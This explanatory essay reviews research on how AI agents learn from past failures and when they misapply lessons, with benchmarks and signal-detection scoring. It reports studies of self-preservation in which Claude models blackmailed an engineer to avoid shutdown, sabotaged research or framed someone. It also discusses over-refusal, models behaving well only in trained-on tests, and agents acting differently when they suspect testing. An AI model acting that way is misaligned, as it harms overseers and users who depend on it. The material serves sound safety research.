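Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason by Analogy via Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained a search to find past problems with the same reasoning pattern, then trained a second model to use what it found. They worked with competition mathematics, in three stages:

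1. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads pairs of solved problems and decides whether they share a way of reasoning, such as a theorem or a proof technique.
2. The search model learns from these verdicts to rank problems with the same reasoning above others.
3. The problem-solving model practises on about 12,500 problems. With each one, it sees the worked example that the search ranks first. It writes 16 answers, and training makes the kind of answer that turned out to be correct more likely.

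The third stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of giving it answers to copy. The second stage adjusts the search model to reduce

loss = −ln( exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*/*τ*) ).

Here *s*⁺ is the search score of an example the judge approved, the sum runs over the scores *s* of all the candidates, and *τ* is set to 0.05. Suppose there are only two candidates, a look-alike that scores 0.7 and the approved example, which scores 0.6. The loss is then about 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore strongly pushes the search model to rank the approved example first, even when the scores are close.

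The average results for the small model Qwen3-1.7B on four mathematics competitions were:

| Reinforcement learning | Example shown in the test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.6% |
| Without examples | None | 43.3% |
| Without examples | Chosen by the trained search | 37.7% |
| With examples from an untrained search | Chosen by the untrained search | 40.7% |
| With examples from the trained search | Chosen by the trained search | 47.4% |

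Good examples hurt performance when the model had not been trained with examples. Training with examples from a poor search didn't help much. The model needed both the better search and the training. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the full method averaged 67.0%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

For one test problem about arranging chairs, the search returned a solved problem about colouring a polygon. Both involve counting arrangements in which neighbours must obey a rule. The model solved the chair problem in 13 of 32 attempts, compared with 1 of 32 for a model trained without examples.

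The search can't have learned much about distant analogies, though, because the judge compared only problems of the same broad type, such as two geometry problems. Xiao and colleagues did this to save money, and justify it by saying that reasoning rarely carries over between types. The results of Goudarzi and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for problems built to share a method. An agent that took the same shortcut would compare database accidents only with other database accidents, so it would miss the link between the staging accident and the storage bucket in case B.

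### Learning to ignore a bad match

An agent also has to learn when to ignore a retrieved case. Xiao and colleagues reward only correct answers, so a model that follows a misleading example loses reward, which should in principle teach it to ignore such examples. Their model seems to have learned this poorly. When they replaced the chosen example with a random one of the same broad type in test runs, the average fell to 37.6%, well below the 43.3% of the model trained and tested without examples.

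*Retrv-R1* (2025) gives more reason for hope. It describes a model that searches collections of images and text. During reinforcement learning, the model began to point out when none of the candidates was correct and to suggest fetching more, without being directly taught to do so. But finding the right picture is a much simpler judgement than deciding whether an old accident is relevant to a new task.

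To practise that judgement, an agent would need tasks in which its stored lesson applies, mixed with similar-looking tasks in which it doesn't. The reward would also have to reflect how much damage each error does. With the earlier figures for the staging database, an agent that earned a point for each correct decision would learn to ignore the note, while one that lost points in proportion to the damage would learn to follow it, or to look up the database's connections if that took little effort.

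The mix of practice tasks matters too. A developer might make the database a live one in half of them, so that the agent meets the danger often enough to learn from it. The agent might then expect danger half the time and be too cautious in a company where it is rare.

### Lessons in add-on weights

The training methods so far change how a model handles past cases in general. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) instead train individual lessons into adapters, small sets of add-on weights that a system can load into a model and remove.

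When the agent fails a task, it reads its own log, works out a lesson and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. It then trains an adapter on them, which takes about a minute and a half on one powerful chip. If *W* is a table of the model's original weights, the model with the adapter uses

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. Only *B* changes during training. It starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until it has learned something. Each adapter trains only about 0.02% as many weights as the model contains. The original weights stay the same, so a new lesson can't overwrite an old one.

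The agent first attempts every task with no adapter. If it fails, the system chooses a lesson by using embeddings to compare the task's description with those of the tasks the stored adapters came from. It loads the adapter from the most similar task, and the agent tries again. In another version, the system loads an adapter only if the similarity reaches a threshold, and otherwise trains a new one. If the second attempt also fails, the agent makes a last attempt without the adapter.

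The researchers tested this on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. With room for just three adapters, the agent's success rate over the whole stream of questions rose from 36.4% to 52.7%.

Part of that gain comes from trying again, since the 36.4% is for a single attempt. In a separate test in which each failed question got its own adapter, success rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. The unchanged model reached 49.7% when it had three attempts at each question and needed only one to succeed, so retrying without any lesson produced about two-thirds of the gain. But the agent with adapters averaged 2.1 attempts per question, while the unchanged model needed six to match it. Putting the same lessons in the prompt instead of in adapters scored 10.3 points lower.

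Two other tests give better evidence that the lessons themselves helped. In one, the agent tried each of 185 tasks it had previously failed three times with adapters and three times without. It solved 18.9% of them all three times with adapters and 9.7% without. In the other, the researchers took 28 adapters from easy GAIA questions and used them on 86 harder ones. The agent solved 35 of these on the first attempt and 44 with the adapters. A second attempt without adapters raised the total only to 37.

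An adapter from the wrong task made the agent do worse than it did with no adapter. This kind of false analogy is hard to catch because nobody can read the lesson in an adapter and see that it doesn't fit. The system relies on the similarity of task descriptions, which would favour case A over case B.

Waiting for a failure before loading a lesson protects the agent from false analogies on its first attempt. In case A, it would run the script on the staging database without interference from the old lesson. But in case B, it would set the expiry rule and could load the lesson only after customers had lost their files. The method suits tasks that the agent can safely repeat. It also needs someone or something to tell the agent that it has failed.

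### Teaching the reasons

Safety training puts lessons into a model's main weights, where they can affect everything it does. Developers look for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on better responses. This can lead to both false analogies and missed ones. The model draws a false analogy when it refuses a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because the wording suggests violence. It misses an analogy when it behaves well in the situations it trained on but badly in a new one that involves the same wrong.

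Anthropic's Claude 4 models made the second error. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the models' training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats without tools. Anthropic then tested them as agents in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by doing something unethical. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened mainly because the safety training didn't cover situations like these.

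The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it then took the unethical option in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of values | about 30 million | about 3% |
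| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice training looked least like the tests, because it has a user facing a dilemma and Claude only discussing what to do, while in the tests Claude itself faces the dilemma and can act on it with tools.

Claude also behaved better after the advice training than after the training that resembled the tests in a separate set of automated audits covering many other situations. Training on situations like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in the audits. This is risky because it removes a warning sign and leaves the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training before its release. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader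 safety training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the right action, and that doing both works best. The second and third rows of the table are good evidence for this. In both, Claude saw an assistant turn down the unethical option in the same kinds of situation. The main difference was how much the assistant said about its values. The researchers got the fuller answers by adding an instruction about values when generating them, then removed it before training.

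The advice also had to be good. In the last stage of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this stage, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so discussing dilemmas isn't enough on its own. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better advice.

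A model can also learn reasons from ordinary text. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers used mostly small and medium-sized Claude models, and they say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work.

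This suggests training an agent that has had the staging accident on explanations of how to tell whether data is disposable, in many settings. Thousands of examples of refusing to run the script on "staging" would probably teach it less about the storage bucket in case B. But the rates in the table measure only how often Claude did something harmful, so a model that refused every task would score a perfect 0%. They can't show whether learning the reasons would also help an agent see that the cleanup in case A is safe.

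## How can the judgement be tested?

A test made up only of dangerous situations can't distinguish good judgement from constant caution. Adding safe situations helps, but only if the two kinds are scored separately. If a lesson applies in half of the tasks, an agent that always obeys it and an agent that never does will both average 50%, though neither judges whether the lesson applies.

Task success is an even rougher guide. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web-browsing agents wrong advice and recorded whether their first action followed it. The small model Gemma-4-E4B followed it in 63% of tasks and Qwen3.5-27B in 66%. On the tasks where it followed the advice, Gemma had a success rate of 21%, compared with 23% on the same tasks without the advice. Qwen's was 24%, compared with 49%. The two models were misled about equally often, but Gemma's success rate fell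 less because it was already low without the advice. Scores in Learn2Play Bench are similarly limited because they show whether an agent improves at a game but not which lessons it misapplied. A test of judgement therefore has to record whether the agent followed the lesson as well as whether it finished the task.

### Four versions of the staging problem

A better test varies two things separately: whether the current case looks like the past one, and whether it contains the old cause. Suppose the agent has the note "never run the cleanup script on staging" and a record of the accident. It then gets one of four tasks:

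| | Old cause present | Old cause absent |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the accident | Run the cleanup script on the staging database. The connection list shows that a billing service now reads from it. | Run the cleanup script on the staging database (case A). The connection list shows only test programs. |
| Looks different | Set a 30-day expiry rule on the "test" bucket (case B). The access log shows that a live service reads older files. | Set a 30-day expiry rule on the "test" bucket. The access log shows that only test programs read older files. |

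An agent that goes by appearance will follow the lesson in both staging tasks and ignore it in both bucket tasks. It will get two of the four right, with one false analogy and one missed analogy. The look-alike and new-surface tasks in *COUNTERMEM* correspond to the two cells where appearance misleads. A test also needs the other two cells, because without them an agent could score well by doing the opposite of what appearance suggests.

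The two tasks in each row should differ only in the fact that matters. The agent must be able to find that fact before it acts, but the task description shouldn't draw attention to it. Running every task without the lesson also helps, because some agents will look up a database's connections before any deletion anyway, and their success isn't evidence of how they use past failures.

### Scoring the two errors separately

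Testers can score such a test using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out faint sounds or spot tumours on scans. The agent scores a hit when it heeds a lesson that applies and a false alarm when it heeds one that doesn't, so missed analogies lower the hit rate and false analogies raise the false-alarm rate. If the agent checks something before acting, the tester scores its final action and counts the checks separately, because checking takes time and effort.

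The theory assumes that each case gives the agent an impression of how strongly the lesson applies. These impressions vary from case to case in a bell curve, which sits higher for cases where the lesson applies. The agent heeds the lesson whenever the impression exceeds some cutoff. The distance between the two curves is the agent's sensitivity, *d′*, and the position of the cutoff is its criterion, *c*:

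*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of case apart has a *d′* of 0. A negative *c* means an agent leans towards following lessons, and a positive *c* means it leans towards ignoring them.

Suppose two agents each face 100 cases where the lesson applies and 100 where it doesn't. Agent 1 follows the lesson in 90 of the cases where it applies and 60 of the cases where it doesn't. Agent 2 follows it in 70 and 10, respectively.

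| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 60% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.77 | 0.38 |

Agent 2 is much better at telling the cases apart, but agent 1 may still be the safer choice. In the staging example, a missed analogy causes a loss of 1000 units and a false one causes a loss of 10. With those values, agent 1's errors lose 10 × 1000 + 60 × 10 = 10,600 units and agent 2's lose 30 × 1000 + 10 × 10 = 30,100. Agent 1 misses 20 fewer analogies and draws 50 more false ones, so in this test it does better whenever a missed analogy causes more than 2.5 times the loss of a false one.

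In real use the danger would be rarer. If it is present on 5 occasions in 100, agent 1 loses 1,070 units over those occasions and agent 2 loses 1,595. An agent that always obeys the note loses only 950, so neither agent's judgement is worth having as it stands. But agent 2 could improve by becoming more cautious. With *p*, *L* and *C* as before, the best criterion is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) × *C* / (*p* × *L*)] / *d′*,

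which is about −0.92 for agent 2. It would then heed the note in 97% of dangerous cases and 51% of safe ones, and lose about 650 units. Agent 1 can't get below about 900 by moving its criterion. Because an instruction can often make an agent more or less cautious, a tester should report *d′* and *c* separately.

The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of a language model. They also can't be used when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 100 hits out of 100 into 99.5%.

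### Avoiding a recorded failure

Among existing tests, *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) deals most directly with learning from failure. It uses 1,821 recorded runs of text games, household chores, online shopping and similar tasks, with the failures in each labelled. An agent first learns from a run containing one of these failures, then from up to nine runs without that type of failure. It then takes over another recorded run just before the same type of failure occurred. This ensures that the agent meets the danger, which it might never reach if it started afresh. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases in which the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

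On a set of text adventure games, Qwen3-32B avoided the failure in 30.1% of cases without learning from earlier runs. Across six methods of learning from those runs, the rate ranged from 29.0% to 43.1%. The average game score, which is the usual measure, would have hidden most of this difference because it was between 23.0 and 25.0 whatever the method. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure more often if the model had correctly diagnosed the earlier one (48.5% against 37.3%), and finding where the earlier failure occurred was not enough.

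*BenchTrace* can detect missed analogies but not false ones, because every case contains the danger. An agent that became too cautious to do anything useful could get a perfect avoidance rate. The game scores suggest this is a real concern. When the recorded failure came from a different game and no other runs came in between, a method called AutoSkill raised the avoidance rate from 26.7% without learning to 46.2%, but lowered the game score from 23.9 to 17.6.

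### Working out a hidden rule

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors. In one task, an agent writes a program that counts flights but leaves out any airline in "review queue B8". The agent knows only that Lufthansa is in the queue. When its program fails in practice, it learns that Thai Airways is in the queue too and that ITA Airways isn't. The hidden rule is that the queue contains the founding members of Star Alliance, a partnership of airlines. In the test, the program has to leave out two founding members that the agent hasn't been told about, including United Airlines, and keep seven similar airlines that aren't in the queue.

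The benchmark has 80 such rules in 20 chains of four, and earlier rules stay in force as new ones arrive. The researchers first checked that the model GPT-6 Luna could identify the members of each group but couldn't guess the group without feedback. They then compared six methods of learning from feedback with keeping the full practice history. The methods include ACE, which edits a list of advice, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a summary after every attempt.

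Leaving out an unseen member counts as a hit here, and leaving out a non-member counts as a false alarm. Applying the formula for *d′* to the published rates gives:

| Model and method | Unseen members left out | Non-members left out | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, full history | 20% | 18% | 0.1 |
| Luna, ACE | 12% | 7–8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, full history | 68% | 17% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 76% | 5–10% | 2.0–2.4 |

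With the full history, Luna leaves out non-members almost as often as unseen members, so it barely distinguishes between them. Testing only unseen members would hide this, because Luna does better on them with the full history than with ACE. The stronger model, Sol, does far better on both unseen members and non-members.

With ACE, Luna tended to write lists of exceptions. In the airline task, it noted that Lufthansa and Thai Airways were in the queue and ITA Airways wasn't, and advised going by the exact name. Notes like this let it pass 95% of the practice levels, but it got only 8% of the test inputs with unseen members right. An agent that learned "not the staging database" and later "not the test bucket" would likewise have recorded two exceptions without learning a lesson about labels.

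Luna's caution may have been reasonable, since many rules fit two members and one non-member. When the researchers specified that each label stands for a well-known group, Luna's overall accuracy with ACE rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. It had therefore missed some analogies because it lacked information about the kind of rule to look for. The researchers also chose rules that were of medium difficulty for Luna, which makes the comparison with Sol slightly uneven.

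### Noticing that a memory is out of date

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where an old memory stops being true without anyone saying so. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then ask directly whether the user still cycles, request a bicycle maintenance plan as if the user still cycled, or request a commuting plan without mentioning the cycling or the injury.

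The benchmark has 400 such scenarios. In half of them, the new fact concerns the same thing as the old one, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, it concerns something else that has consequences for the old fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models without a separate memory system:

| Question | New fact about the same thing | New fact about something else |
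|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

It averaged 55.2%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4. Both models are now well behind the best, but their results suggest that a model can report that a memory is out of date and still act on it when a request assumes it is still true. For example, an agent might correctly report that a billing service now uses the staging database, but still wipe the database when a user writes, "Since staging is disposable, please clear it."

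*STALE* can detect only false analogies. Every scenario contains a change, so an agent could score well by distrusting all its old memories, even if it couldn't recognise which ones still held.

### Two benchmarks called MemTrapBench

Two groups published benchmarks called *MemTrapBench* in the summer of 2026. The one by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) has 1,050 items in which a remembered habit, rule or belief leads to a wrong answer. In 150 of them, the model has been criticised for advice that was wrong in an earlier case but is right in the current one. For example, the model recommends epinephrine for a child with a severe allergic reaction, and the user replies that this child has a rare condition that makes the drug fatal. The model then has to advise on a different, otherwise healthy child who needs the drug.

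On these items, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92% for correctness with no history and 91% when the history mentioned the first child's condition calmly. When the history contained abusive criticism, the score fell to 66%. The relevant facts were the same in both histories, so the harshness of the feedback seems to have made the model apply the lesson too widely. By contrast, Qwen3-30B's overall score on these items was slightly higher with the full history (90%) than without it (87%).

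This benchmark, too, can detect only false analogies, so an agent that ignored its memory would avoid every trap. Wang and colleagues partly make up for this with a second test, LongMemEval, which measures how well models recall facts from long conversations. Warning models about memory traps raised their scores on MemTrapBench by 2.5 to 14.9 points without lowering them on LongMemEval. But recalling a fact is easier to score, and probably easier to do, than using a past lesson when it applies.

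MemTrapBench, by Chen and colleagues, consists of 231 web-browsing tasks, each with a correct route and a tempting wrong one. The researchers put a helpful, wrong or irrelevant memory into the agent's prompt. Qwen3.5-27B completed 22.5% of the tasks without a memory, 53.2% with a helpful one, 1.3% with a wrong one and 23.8% with one from an unrelated task. The test can reveal both errors, because an agent that follows wrong memories completes fewer tasks and one that ignores helpful memories doesn't improve.

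However, following a wrong memory isn't always bad judgement, because many of the wrong memories are plausible and refer to real buttons, and the agent may have no way of recognising them in advance. The fairest tests of judgement are the tasks in which the web page shows the agent an explicit correction and the memory contains an instruction to ignore it. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on these tasks fell from 25% to zero.

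The researchers also told the agent to verify a memory before acting on it, which reduced the harm from wrong memories by 17.2 points and the benefit of helpful ones by 11.0. If a fraction *f* of memories are wrong, this instruction helps overall only when 17.2 × *f* > 11.0 × (1 − *f*), or when *f* is above 39%. Chen and colleagues conclude that it made the agent generally less compliant, which would be a change of criterion. But it removed about four-fifths of the harm and only a third of the benefit, so it may also have improved the agent's sensitivity, though success rates alone can't show whether it did.

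### Altered versions of famous puzzles

A famous puzzle can serve as the past case, because the model has probably seen it in training and may remember the answer. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible if Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick.

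| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The overall scores are almost the same, but the errors are opposite. The models looked for a trick in 83% of the original riddles and 50% of the altered ones, while people did so in 63% and 12%. If looking for a trick counts as heeding a lesson, *d′* is about 0.9 for the models and 1.5 for people, so people were better at telling the two kinds of riddle apart. The models' *c* is −0.5 and people's is 0.4, so the models were much readier to see a trick.

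Models that had memorised a riddle were more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, as expected if they were recalling an answer. The altered riddles test for false analogies. The originals test whether a model uses a familiar approach when it fits, but they don't show whether people miss analogies, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle.

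The nine models, none of which used extended reasoning, scored from 58.5% overall (DeepSeek V3.1) to 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). More reasoning probably helps but may not fully solve the problem. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better on simple problems, but their results still varied strongly between versions of a problem with the same structure and difficulty.

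Disguising a familiar puzzle without changing its mathematics tests for missed analogies. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) did this with well-known probability puzzles, and models' performance fell by more than 20% on average. The paper also altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, but several models still advised switching. The disguised and altered puzzles cover both cells of the two-by-two design where appearance misleads.

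### Who decides that a lesson applies?

All these scores depend on someone's decision about which answers count as correct. People scored 50.5% on the original riddles, but would have scored 36.7% if only the intended solutions had counted. Scores can also vary with the judge model. For a set of items in the first MemTrapBench where the task changes partway through, GPT-5.2 as judge gave answers influenced by memory an average correctness score of 45%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 70%.

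*BenchTrace* uses an automatic rule to decide whether the agent has repeated a failure. In a sample of 180 cases, human and model judges agreed with each other in 132, and the rule matched their judgement in 81.8% of those. The other 48 cases were probably the hardest, so the rule may be less accurate overall.

For the staging tasks, the tester could run the agent's action on a copy of the company's systems and see whether any live service loses data it needs. Even if the action proves harmless, heeding the lesson may have been right, because even a small chance of losing customer records can justify caution. Each task should therefore contain enough evidence to settle whether the lesson applies, or the tester should score the decision by what the agent could have known.

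### Retrieval, chance and suspicion

A low hit rate may come from poor search rather than poor judgement. Chao and colleagues separated the two for a memory system called LightMem. On direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but even when it did, 56% of its answers were wrong. When the question assumed the old fact, 99% were wrong.

A tester can separate finding a lesson from judging whether it applies by running each task twice, once with the lesson in a searchable store and once with it in the prompt. If an agent heeds 40% of applicable lessons when it has to find them and 90% when it receives them, most of its misses come from the search. But supplying a lesson also hints that it matters, as when students were told that a story might help with the radiation problem. The prompt should therefore also contain lessons that don't apply. The legal tests of significant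 distinctions isolated judgement further by supplying the factors too. Where possible, the earlier failure should be the agent's own, because tests that use histories written by researchers can miss much of the harm from outdated experience.

Chance makes *d′* less precise than it looks. With 100 cases of each kind, the difference of 0.78 between agents 1 and 2 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.4. With 25 of each, the interval would be twice as wide and include zero. Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve this, because ten attempts at one riddle provide less evidence about judgement than one attempt at each of ten riddles. Repeats do show how much an agent's behaviour varies. Qiu and colleagues ran each method only once on each chain of rules, so small differences between their methods may not be reliable.

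Finally, an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary work. If a request to clean up staging comes immediately after a warning about staging, the agent might check the connections only because it suspects a trap, and its hit rate would then be a poor guide to its everyday behaviour. Testers can make this less likely by placing the lesson among many others, putting routine tasks between the lesson and the request, and including tasks where no lesson matters. They should also keep some tasks unpublished, because an altered puzzle no longer tests judgement once models have memorised its answer too.
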